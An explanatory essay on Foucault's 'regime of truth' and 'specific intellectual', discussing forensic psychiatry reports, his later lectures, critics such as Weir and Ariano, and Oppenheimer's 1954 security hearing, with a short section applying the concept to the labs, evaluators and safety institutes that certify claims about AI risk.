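# Regimes of truth and the specific intellectual: Foucault's account and the institutions that certify claims about AI risk

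## What Foucault meant by a regime of truth

A regime of truth is the set of rules, procedures, institutions and authorized speakers by which a society separates true statements from false ones and attaches power to the true ones. The term comes from Michel Foucault (1926–1984), a French philosopher and historian who wrote about madness, medicine, prisons and sexuality. He explained it in *Truth and Power* (1976), an interview with Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino, in answer to a question about what intellectuals can do in politics. In the same answer he contrasted the "universal" intellectual, who claims to speak for everyone, with the "specific" intellectual, an expert who acts from a particular position.

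The sociologist Lorna Weir (2008), in *The Concept of Truth Regime*, dates the interview to June 1976. The phrase "regime of truth" appears only in the reply to the last question, and according to a note in the English text, Foucault wrote that reply out instead of speaking it. The passage is about three pages long. Weir counts it among the most celebrated in his work but complains that hardly anyone has developed it. Most of the reasoning behind the passage is in the earlier, spoken part of the interview.

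### Why psychiatry and not physics

Fontana and Pasquino began by asking how Foucault had got from the history of madness to the study of crime. Foucault went back to his student years in the early 1950s, when the French left was debating the political status of science against the background of the Lysenko affair, in which the Soviet state had made the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics into official doctrine. Foucault wanted to know how a body of knowledge relates to the political and economic structures around it. He thought that asking this of theoretical physics or organic chemistry set "the threshold of possible explanations impossibly high". Psychiatry looked easier to study because its scientific standing was low and its practice depended on a range of institutions, economic requirements and worries about social order. If knowledge and power do intertwine, this should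 be visible with more certainty in psychiatry. Medicine, which he took up in *The Birth of the Clinic*, was a harder case because it had a firmer scientific framework, though it too was deeply rooted in social structures.

Foucault chose psychiatry because it was a favourable case, which limits what he can claim. A finding about psychiatry may not hold for physics, and nothing in the interview shows that it does. Don T. Deere makes this restriction explicit in the reference entry *Truth*, writing that Foucault had no interest in a critique of science as such, only in bodies of knowledge that take human beings as their object.

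Foucault said the French intellectual left met this work with silence until about 1968, and he offered three reasons. Marxist academics wanted recognition from the universities, so they took up the "noblest" problems, those of mathematics and physics. Party orthodoxy had no approved vocabulary for the political effects of psychiatry. He also suspected, but was not sure, that people close to the Communist Party preferred to avoid the subject of internment because of what they sensed about the Soviet camps.

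Earlier in the interview, Foucault had used the word "régime" in a narrower sense, also when discussing medicine. Within twenty-five or thirty years towards the end of the eighteenth century, medical writing broke with its old propositions and its old ways of speaking and seeing. Foucault described this as a change in the rules for which statements are scientifically acceptable, rather than as the correction of errors or a new theory. Only statements that are acceptable under these rules can be scientifically verified or falsified. "Regime of truth" extends this idea from one science to a whole society.

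### The trouble with "ideology"

Marxists of the period used the word "ideology" for knowledge that serves power. Foucault said the notion was difficult to use and gave three reasons.

Foucault had three objections to the concept of ideology. First, it always stands in opposition to something that is supposed to count as truth, so anyone who uses the word is already separating science from distortion. Foucault wanted to study historically how discourses that are in themselves neither true nor false come to have the effects of truth. Second, he thought the concept necessarily refers to a subject, a mind that holds the ideas, whereas he was trying to explain historically how subjects of a given kind come about. Third, the concept makes ideology a by-product of some material or economic base. Foucault believed that the production of truth did more than reflect an economy, and in the written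 answer he called the modern regime of truth a condition for the formation and development of capitalism.

Foucault concluded that the notion of ideology "cannot be used without circumspection", but he did not reject it outright. Someone who exposes an ideology expects to find a truer account underneath. Deere describes this as the hope, behind the slogan of speaking truth to power, that the facade of power will fall once enough incriminating truth comes out. Foucault instead expected to find only another set of rules for telling true from false, with its own effects.

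### The definition

"Each society has its régime of truth", Foucault wrote, and he added as a gloss its "general politics" of truth. He then listed what such a regime consists of:

- the types of discourse that the society accepts and makes function as true;
- the mechanisms and "instances" (deciding bodies, such as a court or a board of examiners) that let people tell true statements from false ones;
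- the means by which each is sanctioned, that is, what follows from a statement's counting as true or as false;
- the techniques and procedures that the society values as ways of acquiring truth;
- the status of those whose task it is to say what counts as true.

The list is compressed, and Foucault did not illustrate it in the interview, but he had worked through a suitable case about a year and a half earlier. On 8 January 1975 he opened his lecture course *Les anormaux* ("The Abnormal") at the Collège de France by reading aloud psychiatrists' reports to French criminal courts. He did not arrange this material under the 1976 headings, so the match is a matter of interpretation, but it is close.

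### A psychiatrist's report in a criminal trial

The longest of the reports dated from 1955. A woman had killed her small daughter, and her lover, whom Foucault called A., was accused of inciting her. The experts declined to say whether he had. They assumed, as a hypothesis, that he had influenced her somehow, and described the kind of man who would have done it. He was illegitimate, uneasy in the social world he had risen into, and fond of paradox and disorder, and he had many mistresses. They borrowed some terms from literature, such as "bovarysme", after Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, for the habit of imagining oneself other than one is. They concluded that A. had no mental illness and was fully responsible. Another report, from a blackmail case of the 1970s, was openly abusive. Its author wrote that three thousand years earlier one of the defendants would have lived in Sodom, and that fire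 from heaven would have justly punished him.

The audience laughed, and Foucault began his analysis from that laughter. These texts could help decide whether a man went free or, in the extreme case, whether he lived. Courts treated them as discourse of truth because qualified people wrote them from within a scientific institution. They were also ridiculous, and Foucault thought that a discourse with all three properties deserved some attention.

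The accepted type of discourse here is scientific testimony, and its privilege is odd because French law had officially abolished such privileges. Before the Revolution, judges added up evidence on a fixed scale of full proofs, half-proofs and indications, and three quarters of a proof could bring three quarters of a punishment. Reformers replaced this arithmetic with the principle of *intime conviction*, under which a judge or juror may weigh any evidence but may convict only when personally certain. Any thinking person could now reach the truth of a case, and Foucault already spoke of a "regime of universal truth". In practice, he argued, some statements still carried more weight than others, regardless of their reasoning. Police testimony did so because a sworn officer gave it, and expert reports did so because their authors' scientific status brought a presumption of truth.

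Judges and jurors are among the court's mechanisms for separating true from false, but much of the sorting happens in the questions the court puts to the psychiatrist. Under Article 64 of the 1810 Penal Code, there was neither crime nor offence if the accused had been in a state of dementia at the time of the act. The psychiatrist had to answer yes or no, and the accused was sent to hospital or punished accordingly. In 1905 a ministerial circular moved the inquiry to whether the accused had mental anomalies connected in some way with the offence. A later circular, which Foucault dated with some hesitation to 1958, kept the Article 64 question and added three more: whether the person was dangerous, whether a penal sanction could have any effect on him, and whether he was curable or could readapt. A finding that someone is "dangerous" can be true or false only once an authority has made dangerousness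 something experts report on.

The sanction is easiest to see for statements that count as true. Three leading experts wrote of one murderer that he had tyrannized his parents with scenes as a child, and that he loved firearms and fast cars; the court sentenced him to death, and he was guillotined. In another case the courts had two suspects for the killing of a young woman. The psychiatrists credited the first, a prominent local man, with his degrees, his military service, and a taste for tennis, hunting and sailing. They found the other, a youth of eighteen or twenty, immature, poorly structured and deeply unbalanced. Both descriptions went to the chamber that would decide on the indictment. Foucault concluded that the psychiatrist had begun to judge guilt itself. The lecture offers less about the penalties for statements that count as false, except that these reports were not penalized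 for their poor quality. Foucault used "grotesque" as a technical term for a discourse or a person whose status confers effects of power that its intrinsic quality ought to rule out.

Experts favoured biography, searching the defendant's past for minor faults, none of them illegal, such as laziness, truancy, playing with wooden weapons or cutting the heads off cabbages, and presenting them as small rehearsals for the crime. Foucault noticed how often the word "already" appeared in these accounts, which made the accused resemble his crime before he had committed it. In the early nineteenth century, he argued, experts such as the psychiatrist Esquirol had simply brought to court the medical knowledge they had formed in hospitals. By the 1970s, courts valued a procedure that psychiatry itself had largely given up. Foucault knew few psychiatrists who would have dared to sign such texts in ordinary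 practice, yet psychiatrists signed them for judges.

The last element is the status of the speaker. Foucault told his audience that the psychiatrists who wrote the reports were among the greatest names in French legal psychiatry, and their standing gave the reports an authority that the reasoning could not. *Defending Society From the Abnormal* (Stone, 2004) summarizes the result as a set of doublings. The report adds a second object to the offence, the defendant's abnormal character, and turns the offender into a "delinquent" who was like his crime all along. It also produces a "doctor-judge" and a court that would rather treat than punish.

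Foucault foresaw the complaint that he had maliciously picked the worst examples. He answered that the reports had got worse relative to medicine since the 1820s, but this does not settle how typical his examples were, and they were only a short series from between 1955 and 1974. That matters less for the concept than one might expect, because a careful report would have been given the same presumption of truth as a foolish one. The foolish reports are useful because they show that a report could have standing without being good. But Foucault could see this only by judging the reports against the ordinary standards of a scientific discipline, as he did when he said that the experts wrote far below the level of the psychiatry of their day, and his account of the regime gives no substitute for those standards.

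### The political economy of truth

Foucault meant his definition to hold for every society, which surprised Weir because Foucault was so suspicious of universals. He was more specific about modern Western societies, listing five traits of their "political economy" of truth, meaning how truth is produced, demanded, distributed and controlled.

For Foucault, truth centres on the form of scientific discourse and on the institutions that produce it. Economic and political demand for it is constant, since industry needs it as much as government does. It circulates very widely through schools and the information media, where people consume it. A few large apparatuses, including the university, the army, writing and the media, have dominant, though not always exclusive, control over its production and transmission. Truth is also contested in political debate and social conflict, in what people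 usually call ideological struggles.

The expert report clearly shows at least the first two of these traits. It borrowed its authority from science, and the courts kept asking for more such reports, which Foucault called the daily bread of criminal justice. Readers who take the regime for a closed system tend to overlook the fifth trait, that conflict over what counts as true is, for Foucault, a normal part of the regime.

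Weir objects to the first of these traits, arguing that Foucault put too much weight on scientific and near-scientific truth. In her view, several kinds of truth coexist in modern societies, including those of government, religion and everyday common knowledge. Her example is the American dispute over "intelligent design", which she reads as a contest between two such kinds. The criticism seems right as a description of public life. It weakens the list of traits more than the definition, which leaves open how many types of discourse a society accepts.

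### Truth and power in a circle

The written answer ends with a handful of propositions, the best known being that truth and power are in a circular relation. Systems of power produce and sustain truth, and truth has effects of power that extend those systems. Foucault was relying on his argument earlier in the interview that people would hardly obey power if it only forbade things. Power holds, he argued, because it also produces things, including knowledge.

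The courtroom case shows how the circle works. The state appoints psychiatrists, frames their questions and gives their answers a privileged place in the file. The law punishes only acts that it has defined in advance, and no law forbids emotional imbalance or perverted pride, but once an expert has presented such traits as the root of the crime, the court can act on them. Foucault thought that the expert's report contributed nothing to knowledge, and that this did not matter because its essential role was to legitimate, in the form of science, the extension of punishment to something other than the offence. This produced a new object, the dangerous individual, who is neither exactly sick nor exactly criminal, and a chain of institutions to manage him, from the clinic to the prison. Those institutions in turn need experts.

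Foucault carefully separated two senses of "truth". In these sentences he meant the rules by which people separate the true from the false and attach specific effects of power to the true, rather than "the ensemble of truths which are to be discovered and accepted". Whether A. incited a murder is a question about truth in the everyday sense, and its answer does not depend on what the experts wrote. Who may testify about his mind, in reply to which questions and with what weight, is a question about truth in Foucault's sense. He was interested in the struggle over the status of truth and its economic and political role, which he expressly distinguished from a struggle on behalf of truth. Deere concludes that placing mental illness within a regime of truth does not mean calling it false or illusory. Foucault's wording sometimes blurs the distinction. He kept using one word for both senses,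 sometimes in inverted commas and sometimes without, and a sentence such as "truth is already power" sounds like a claim about facts when it concerns the rules.

The two senses also explain his political aim. He called freeing truth from every system of power a "chimera", since no one can sort true from false without some rules, and rules have effects. But people can detach the power of truth from the particular forms of social, economic and cultural domination within which it now operates. He told intellectuals that their essential problem lay in the institutions that produce truth, not in what other people think. For the expert report, this would mean changing who appoints the expert, what the court may ask, and whether a defendant can answer with an expert of his own, rather than educating jurors. These reforms are only an illustration. Foucault proposed none in the interview, and he did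 not describe what a better regime would look like or how one would recognize it.

Foucault wrote that his account must seem confused and uncertain. He offered it above all as a hypothesis, and its closing propositions as suggestions for further testing, "not firm assertions". Weir holds that Foucault coined the term "regime of truth" for this interview and then never used it again. But a commentary at Columbia Law School finds the concept earlier, in the first chapter of *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison, and Lorenzini's *What is a 'Regime of Truth'?* (2013) follows it into the lectures of 1980, where Foucault redefined it around the subject who accepts a truth. He later also spoke of a "site of veridiction", a place or practice whose results people take to show what is true or false.

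### Institutions that certify claims about AI risk

Foucault wrote nothing about the risks of artificial intelligence, but the questions on his list apply to any field in which a few bodies give claims their standing, and AI risk is such a field. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They test their own models and publish the results, with their judgment of the risks, in documents called system cards. Evaluators are outside organizations, such as the American non-profit METR, that run structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probability estimates from many people on questions about the future and settle each question by rules written beforehand. Safety institutes are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test models and advise ministers.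 Some of the claims these institutions make concern dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others concern loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and that those people will be unable to stop them. Others concern when machines will match human experts at most kinds of work, or take over the research that improves AI. Hardly anyone who reads such a claim, including legislators and journalists, can repeat the test or inspect the model behind it.

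## Does the concept reduce truth to power?

People who cannot repeat a test have to rely on whoever ran it, and Foucault's 1976 definition can make that reliance look naive. If a society's rules and authorized speakers determine what counts as true, and power sustains them, a true statement might be no more than one that the right people have approved. Foucault did not accept this conclusion. He reworked the concept in his 1979 and 1980 lectures, which later readers have used to defend it against the charge that it reduces truth to power.

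### The market as a test of government

In his 1979 lecture course *The Birth of Biopolitics*, Foucault took the market as his example. From the Middle Ages to the start of the eighteenth century, he argued, the market was above all a place of justice. Authorities regulated what sellers could bring, how they made it, what duties they paid and what they charged. People expected a just price, one in proper relation to the work done, the merchants' needs, and the buyers' needs and means. The rules had to let at least some of the poor buy basic goods such as food. The authorities also wanted to protect buyers from bad goods and dishonest sellers. Foucault called such a market a "site of jurisdiction".

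In the middle of the eighteenth century this understanding changed. Economic writers and officials came to think that the market obeyed spontaneous mechanisms, which interference would only distort. Left alone, it would produce a price that expressed the relation between the cost of production and the extent of demand. The French writer Boisguilbert called this the natural price, and the physiocrats, a school of French economists, called it the good price. Foucault argued that prices formed in this way gave people a standard for deciding which government measures were correct and which were mistaken, not that some prices are true and others false. The market had become a site of veridiction, or "a site of verification-falsification for governmental practice".

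Foucault's claim was about markets in general, but grain, which he had discussed the year before, illustrates it well. If a government capped the price of grain so that the poor could afford bread, an official of the older kind would ask whether the capped price was fair to buyer and seller. His successor would ask what the price would have been without the cap. If the cap had driven grain off the market, he would call it an error, even if it was just.

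Foucault denied that economists had simply talked rulers into this. They mattered because they showed governments where to look for the truth about their own policies. He also refused to attribute the change to one cause, and listed an influx of gold alongside fairly stable currencies, growth in population and output, more intensive farming, the arrival of technicians in government, and the new theoretical treatment of economic problems. He claimed to show how the change had become possible, and thought it futile to try to show that it was necessary.

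The example is hard to reconcile with reading Foucault to mean that truth always serves the powerful. A government that accepted market prices as a test also accepted a limit on what it could sensibly do, and Foucault then asked how it could write this respect for truth into law. He did not present the limit as a liberation, though. In the age of what he called "frugal government", governments also extended their activity, and people revolted against it.

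In the lecture, Foucault also gave a more careful definition than in his 1976 answer. He described a regime of veridiction as the set of rules by which people can establish which statements in a given discourse can be described as true or false, not as a law of truth. His wording leaves it unclear whether the rules only pick out the statements that are open to testing or also supply the method of testing them. On either reading, the rules do not determine the result. Officials who treat the price of grain as a test still have to find out what the price is.

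Foucault then said he saw no point in a political critique of knowledge that hunts for power behind every truth, because there is "just as much abuse of power in the lie or error". With psychiatry, he wanted to know what conditions had let people make statements about madness that the rules of medicine could treat as true or false. He would not call psychiatry oppressive on the grounds that it was false, or on the grounds that it was true. He remarked that nineteenth-century doctors said many stupid things about sex, but that listing their mistakes does little good. He thought a historian should instead work out which rules let them assert those things as truths.

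Foucault kept the term "regime of truth" after 1976 but changed its meaning. He used it several times in this lecture, beside the newer "regime of veridiction", so Weir was wrong to write in 2008 that he had abandoned it. The French edition of *The Birth of Biopolitics* (2004) was already in print when she wrote, but the next year's lectures, *On the Government of the Living*, were not published in French until 2012 (Gros, *Confess and Obey*, 2014). According to *Government of the living*, the Collège de France's web page about the 1980 course, Foucault was continuing there a history of "regimes of truth" that runs through all his lectures. Gordon's *The Christian Art of Being Governed* (2015) describes the second part of the course as a study of early Christian regimes of truth.

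### "It is true, therefore I submit"

By 1980 Foucault wanted to get rid of the pairing of power and knowledge on which the 1976 definition rested. Lorenzini (2020), in *Anarcheology and the Emergence of the Alethurgic Subject*, describes two changes. Foucault had already replaced "power" with "government", meaning any way of directing people's conduct, including one's own, and he now replaced "knowledge" with a broader idea of truth. He used "alethurgy" for all the procedures, spoken or not, by which people bring to light what they lay down as true. These include scientific proof and Christian confession, in which believers examine their thoughts and put them into words for someone else.

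Foucault now defined a regime of truth as whatever determines "the obligations of individuals with regard to the procedures of manifestation of truth". This definition describes what a person has to do, whereas the 1976 list had described institutions. A Christian had to believe certain things, and also to discover and tell the truth about himself. Foucault thought that people in the West still had this second duty, even outside religion.

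Lorenzini (2016), in *Daniele Lorenzini on On the Government of the Living*, reconstructs the argument behind the new definition. Foucault denied the natural belief that truth needs no help and that anyone who sees that something is true has to give way to it. Truth does not create the rights that it has over people, he said, or punish those who disobey it. Under every piece of reasoning lies a commitment of the form "it is true, therefore I submit". Logic and evidence can establish that something is true, but the "therefore" belongs to the person who accepts the truth and to the society that taught him to accept it. Often the step is so habitual that people hardly notice they have taken it, and they feel that the truth itself has forced them. Foucault called the "therefore" a "historical-cultural problem" because it does not come from the content of the truth, and people have made the step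 in different ways at different times. Whoever makes it also becomes the kind of person whom truths of this sort can bind.

Foucault tested the argument on a case that seems to refute it, a truth that appears to compel assent without help from society. In the *Meditations*, Descartes doubts everything he can until he reaches one thing he cannot doubt, that he thinks and therefore exists. Foucault answered that a person can say "I think, therefore I am" in this way only if he is "qualified in a certain way", which means that he must not be mad, and that both he and his society must have come to see him as sane. This limits who can present such an inference as reasoning and expect to build on it, but the inference itself still holds, because a mad person who thinks also exists.

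The word "submit" fits belief poorly. Someone who accepts that a statement is true already believes it, so there is hardly any room for a further act of submission. There is much more room for it in conduct. A smoker can accept that smoking shortens life and keep smoking without contradicting himself. He will stop only if he also wants to live longer, thinks he owes it to his family, or grants his doctor some authority over his habits, and these attitudes have a history. Similarly, a believer may accept that he has sinned, but the fact of the sin does not oblige him to describe it to another person. History also shapes which procedures people trust, for instance whether they think a laboratory result should override what a patient feels. Foucault's argument is strong for conduct and for trust in procedures, but weak if he meant that belief itself always needs a socially taught "therefore".

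Foucault said in 1980 that he wanted to write a history of "the force of truth", and Lorenzini used the phrase as the title of a 2023 book. According to the summary in Foucault News' *Daniele Lorenzini, The Force of Truth*, Foucault asked how some claims to truth gain the power to govern people's conduct while others do not, but he did not question truth itself. This also explains how he could call science one regime of truth among many. Lorenzini takes him to mean that science and religion each tie people to their truths in their own way, and that each tie helps to govern them. He denies that Foucault meant the two are basically the same, or that it does not matter which of them people base their beliefs on.

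### Weir's four kinds of truth

Weir's complaint that Foucault overrated scientific truth is based on a distinction between four "truth formulae". They differ in how words relate to things, in who speaks, and in what people take to be the opposite of truth.

| Kind of truth | Where it occurs | Its opposite | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veridical | The sciences | Error | A researcher who stays out of the text |
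| Governmental | Economics, psychiatry and other knowledge that authorities use to manage people | Error and disorder | Often an official body, such as a commission |
| Symbolic | Religion, politics and law | Incoherence and disorder | Someone who makes an invisible thing present, such as God or "the people" |
| Mundane | Everyday life | The lie | Anyone |

The third column is the most useful. A man who forgets to buy milk has made a mistake, but nobody accuses him of lying. A scientist who makes an honest mistake has still failed by the standard of veridical truth. People who argue past each other may be applying different standards of failure.

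The Discovery Institute, an American non-profit, leads the campaign in the United States for "intelligent design", the view that an intelligent cause best explains certain features of the universe and of living things. In Pennsylvania, the Dover school board required teachers to read a statement before lessons on evolution that presented intelligent design as a challenge to the theory. Parents sued, and a federal court ruled that intelligent design was religious rather than scientific, so requiring schools to teach it violated the Constitution. Weir reads the campaign as an attempt to colonize veridical truth with symbolic truth. People know the designer only through what the institute and its allies tell them, and the campaign's purpose is to restore order and meaning to a world that, in their view, science has disordered. Scientists replied that nobody had done any research on the idea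 or published evidence for it in a peer-reviewed journal.

The case supports Weir's claim that there are several kinds of truth, but it also supports Foucault. The campaigners claimed to meet the standards of science rather than asking schools to teach a religious truth next to a scientific one, presumably because only a scientific claim could get into a biology lesson. A court, the kind of deciding body Foucault had listed, then decided which claim was scientific. So several kinds of truth coexisted, but a claim had to count as scientific to be taught in biology. Weir can accommodate this, since she says Foucault should have shown how scientific knowledge dominates the other kinds instead of treating it as the only one.

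She also disputes that truth and power always reinforce each other. In her account, a kind of truth gains effects of power only when attached to particular arrangements, such as a system of discipline, and it can also work against them. She cites bloggers who criticized the second Iraq war, one of whom had served there and wanted to report what he saw because the news did not reflect it. They turned the everyday rule that people should not lie against those in power. In the 1979 lecture, Foucault describes how the truth of the market limited what governments could do, which contradicts Weir's claim that he never considered that modern truth might do anything except strengthen power.

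### What the critic stands on

The most serious objection remains unanswered. Ariano (2023), in *Regimi di verità foucaultiani e atti linguistici austiniani*, an Italian article on Lorenzini's book, sorts the critics into two groups. Nancy Fraser, and Jürgen Habermas in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), object that Foucault offers no general, well-founded norms, and so gives people who want to criticize an institution neither solid reasons nor practical direction. Hilary Putnam, and Charles Taylor in *Foucault on Freedom and Truth* (1984), object to his account of truth itself.

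The two complaints combine into a single argument. If statements are true only by the rules of some regime, then a critic who calls a psychiatrist's court report worthless is right only by the rules of her own regime, and the psychiatrist can answer that the report was sound by his. She can point out that the rules differ, but she cannot say that hers are better, because that would be another judgment under some set of rules. Replacing one regime with another would then never be an improvement, and she could give nobody a reason to work for it. Ariano also quotes the philosopher Diego Marconi, who compared Foucault to someone who sees Kepler's laws only as the product of certain intellectual models in a certain society and refuses to see them as a description of how the planets move.

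The argument depends on its opening supposition, which treats "counts as true under the rules" as if it meant "is true because of the rules". Foucault's definitions of 1976 and 1979 require only the first. A historian can explain why astronomers came to accept a particular kind of proof without affecting whether planets move in ellipses. If Foucault leaves out the planets, he limits his subject without denying anything about astronomy. Marconi's complaint would be fair against a writer who used the history of Kepler's laws as evidence against them.

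It is less certain that Foucault always kept to the modest version. In 1974 he contrasted the truth of science, which anyone can in principle demonstrate anywhere with the right instruments, with an older kind that occurs as an event, at a favourable moment and through a privileged person, as at the oracle of Delphi. He then claimed that scientific demonstration derives from the older kind and is only one form of it. Lorenzini, in *A Dispatch from Paris*, insists that this does not make truth "nothing else than power". But he also concludes that people should always ask how truth is produced rather than how it is discovered, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Foucault left truth itself alone. Lorenzini (2010), in *Para acabar con la verdad-demostración*, went further and called it wholly un-Foucauldian to suppose that people in different ages reached one unchanging truth by different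 routes. He wrote that they reached different truths, and then added "different conceptions of truth", which is a much weaker claim.

By 2023 Lorenzini had, in Ariano's account, drawn a firmer line between "games of truth", the rules by which participants in a science or other practice verify statements, and "regimes of truth", the practices that lead people to submit to the results. On this view, the political struggle is over regimes. Ariano doubts that the distinction holds for everything Foucault wrote. In *Discipline and Punish* and the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault seems to argue that games and regimes of truth worked together to bring criminality, perversion and even sexuality into being as objects of knowledge, before anyone could have thought "therefore I submit". Ariano worries that the distinction makes science politically neutral again, although he sees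 the advantage of making Foucault usable by scholars put off by his reputation as a relativist.

Ariano's doubt seems right about the texts, but it brings back less relativism than one might fear. Courts and psychiatrists created the category of the dangerous individual, but their rules did not determine whether a man they called dangerous went on to attack anyone. Predictions based on an invented category can fail like any others. A critic can show that a report was mistaken and also ask whether courts should use the category at all.

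The demand for norms is harder to meet. Foucault replied in 1980 that no power is obvious or inevitable and that none is intrinsically legitimate. Lorenzini adds that Foucault thought people may always ask whether it would be better to be governed differently, though he did not think power bad in itself or expect a society without it. Foucault's position opens every arrangement to question, including the critic's preferred replacement, but it gives no standard for "better".

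Lorenzini also holds that facts have no critical force on their own. Ariano supports this by pointing out that much of the public is unmoved when experts correct false claims about climate change or about immigration and crime. This evidence is ambiguous because many of these people may not believe the experts, in which case they reject the claim that "it is true" and never reach the "therefore".

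Ariano cites a better example from an interview with Foucault. Doctors proposed to treat homosexual men with hormones, and the men replied that they did not want the doctors' hormones, and that if they took any, they would take women's hormones and really become women. Without disputing what hormones do, they rejected the conduct that the doctors had attached to this knowledge. They relied on what they wanted for themselves, without a general theory of justice. Ariano calls the force of such criticism immanent and historical, meaning that it comes from the situation people are in.

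This is a valid but limited ground for criticism. A parent who accepts that a vaccine prevents measles but refuses it for a child also accepts a medical fact and rejects the conduct that doctors attach to it. Foucault's account describes both refusals equally well. To defend the homosexual men and not the parent, one has to argue that adults may decide what happens to their own bodies and that a child's health limits what a parent may decide. The concept of a regime of truth contains neither principle.

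## Universal and specific intellectuals: Voltaire, Oppenheimer and the prison campaign

The men who refused the doctors' hormones spoke about their own bodies and needed no philosopher to speak for them. Foucault thought that French intellectuals had been slow to accept that people could do this. In his last answer in *Truth and Power*, he wrote that for a long time the left-wing intellectual had spoken as "master of truth and justice" on behalf of everyone, and that others had granted him the right. Foucault called this figure the universal intellectual. He thought that another figure, the specific intellectual, had emerged since the Second World War, who takes part in politics through his own work, for instance in a hospital or a laboratory, and through the knowledge it gives him.

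### The jurist and the expert

Foucault gave the two figures different ancestors. The universal intellectual descends from the jurist, or from anyone who invoked a just law, binding on all, against despotism and the arrogance of wealth. Foucault names Voltaire as the prototype without elaborating, but the affair of Jean Calas illustrates the type. In 1762 judges in Toulouse convicted Calas, a Protestant merchant, of murdering his son and had him executed. Voltaire had no official role in the case and no expert knowledge of the death. He relied on argument and his fame as a writer to contest the verdict, and in 1765 judges in Paris cleared Calas's name. This fits Foucault's remark that the universal intellectual invokes universal justice "if necessary against the legal professions themselves".

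The writer later became the fullest example, because he expressed values in which all readers could recognize themselves. Foucault also thought the role owed something to a "faded Marxism". In that theory, the proletariat carries the interests of all humanity because of its historical position, though it is barely conscious of doing so. The intellectual chose to carry the same interests consciously, and so could claim to put into words what the workers only embodied.

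The specific intellectual descends from the savant, or expert. Foucault first saw him clearly in the evolutionists after Darwin, who intervened in political struggles in the name of a scientific truth from one field. He did not present this as progress, noting that evolutionary theory had "highly ambiguous" effects on criminology, psychiatry and eugenics. An expert who brings his science into politics may therefore do harm with it. Émile Zola is a mixed case. In 1898 he publicly accused the French army of condemning an innocent officer, Alfred Dreyfus, and for Foucault he typified the universal intellectual. But he also drew on medical and evolutionary theories that he believed were scientific and, in Foucault's view, understood poorly.

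The change mattered most for people who had not been counted as intellectuals. Technicians, magistrates and teachers had seemed merely competent servants of the state or of capital, while the writer seemed a free mind. Once people's own jobs could become a political matter, they no longer had to be writers to count as intellectuals. Magistrates could now exchange ideas with psychiatrists, and doctors with social workers, often through the universities, which Foucault called "exchangers". He thought this had also brought intellectuals closer to ordinary people, because they now dealt with everyday problems and often faced the same adversaries as the workers did, such as the police, the courts and property speculators.

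Foucault's history is only a sketch, and he said himself that the subject needed proper study. He placed the specific intellectual's first appearance at the end of the nineteenth century and his real emergence after 1945, with an acceleration around 1960. The universal intellectual had not disappeared. Jean-Paul Sartre, the philosopher and novelist whom many people saw as its living example, was still joining protests in the 1970s, sometimes beside Foucault.

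### Oppenheimer before the security board

Foucault suggested that J. Robert Oppenheimer marked the transition from the universal to the specific intellectual. Oppenheimer was the American physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States built the first atomic bombs. Foucault argued that he could intervene in politics because he had a direct and local relation to scientific knowledge and institutions. Yet nuclear weapons threatened the whole human race, so what he said as an expert could also be a message for everyone. Foucault thought this was the first time that political powers in the West had "hounded" an intellectual because of the knowledge at his disposal, and no longer because of some general discourse. The restriction to the West matters because Soviet geneticists who opposed Lysenko had already gone to prison.

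After the war Oppenheimer often used his position to try to influence nuclear policy. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history that reproduces many of the documents, describes his part in a 1946 plan for the international control of atomic energy. In 1949 he chaired the committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds. President Truman ordered the work to continue.

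Oppenheimer also attacked secrecy. On Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme in 1950, he objected that the government was making decisions about the hydrogen bomb based on secret facts. Truth could not be determined, he said, "without the give and take of debate or criticism". In *Foreign Affairs* in 1953, he gave the example of the physicist Ernest Lawrence and General Leslie Groves, two of the best-informed men of the wartime project, who had publicly doubted the evidence of Soviet atomic progress. Both had since left the relevant government work and could no longer see that evidence, and he wrote that their public advice was wrong as a result. Security clearances therefore protected documents and also determined who could speak about the arms race with any chance of being right.

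In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and on 23 December the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his left-wing friends and activities between 1938 and 1943. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, persuaded other scientists not to work on it, and slowed its development.

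A three-man board heard forty witnesses between 12 April and 6 May 1954. According to *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended*, a newspaper report from that June on Papers Past, the board agreed unanimously that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets. But its chairman, Gordon Gray, and the industrialist Thomas Morgan voted against restoring his clearance. They cited serious disregard for the security system, susceptibility to influence, "disturbing" conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme, and a lack of candour in his testimony. Ward Evans, the scientist on the board, dissented and called the decision a black mark on the country.

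The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) made the final decision on 29 June, by four votes to one. Lewis Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion, Thomas Murray agreed in a separate opinion, and Henry Smyth dissented. The majority cited "fundamental defects" of character and long association with Communists. Its main example of bad character dated from the war, when Oppenheimer's friend Haakon Chevalier sounded him out about passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months before reporting the approach and then told a security officer a story that he admitted at the hearing was false.

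The majority expressly denied that it or the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. The board's third ground makes that hard to accept, even if one separates conduct from opinion. The hydrogen bomb also appeared in the Atomic Energy Commission's own list of his falsehoods. The fifth item was his failure to mention that an absent colleague had leaned towards building the bomb.

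*Dissenting Opinion of Henry de Wolf Smyth* (1954) argued that the only proper question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, and that nothing in the record showed he ever had. Smyth thought Oppenheimer's lie about the Chevalier incident was inexcusable, but noted that it was eleven years old and had not been repeated. He wrote that the security system "is nothing to worship".

### Was it his knowledge?

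If "the knowledge at his disposal" means the secrets Oppenheimer knew, Foucault's explanation is weak. Borden's letter raised the fear of espionage, and Eisenhower took it seriously enough to order that Oppenheimer's access to secrets be cut off immediately. But the board found that Oppenheimer could keep secrets, and the Commission's majority did not claim that he had given any away.

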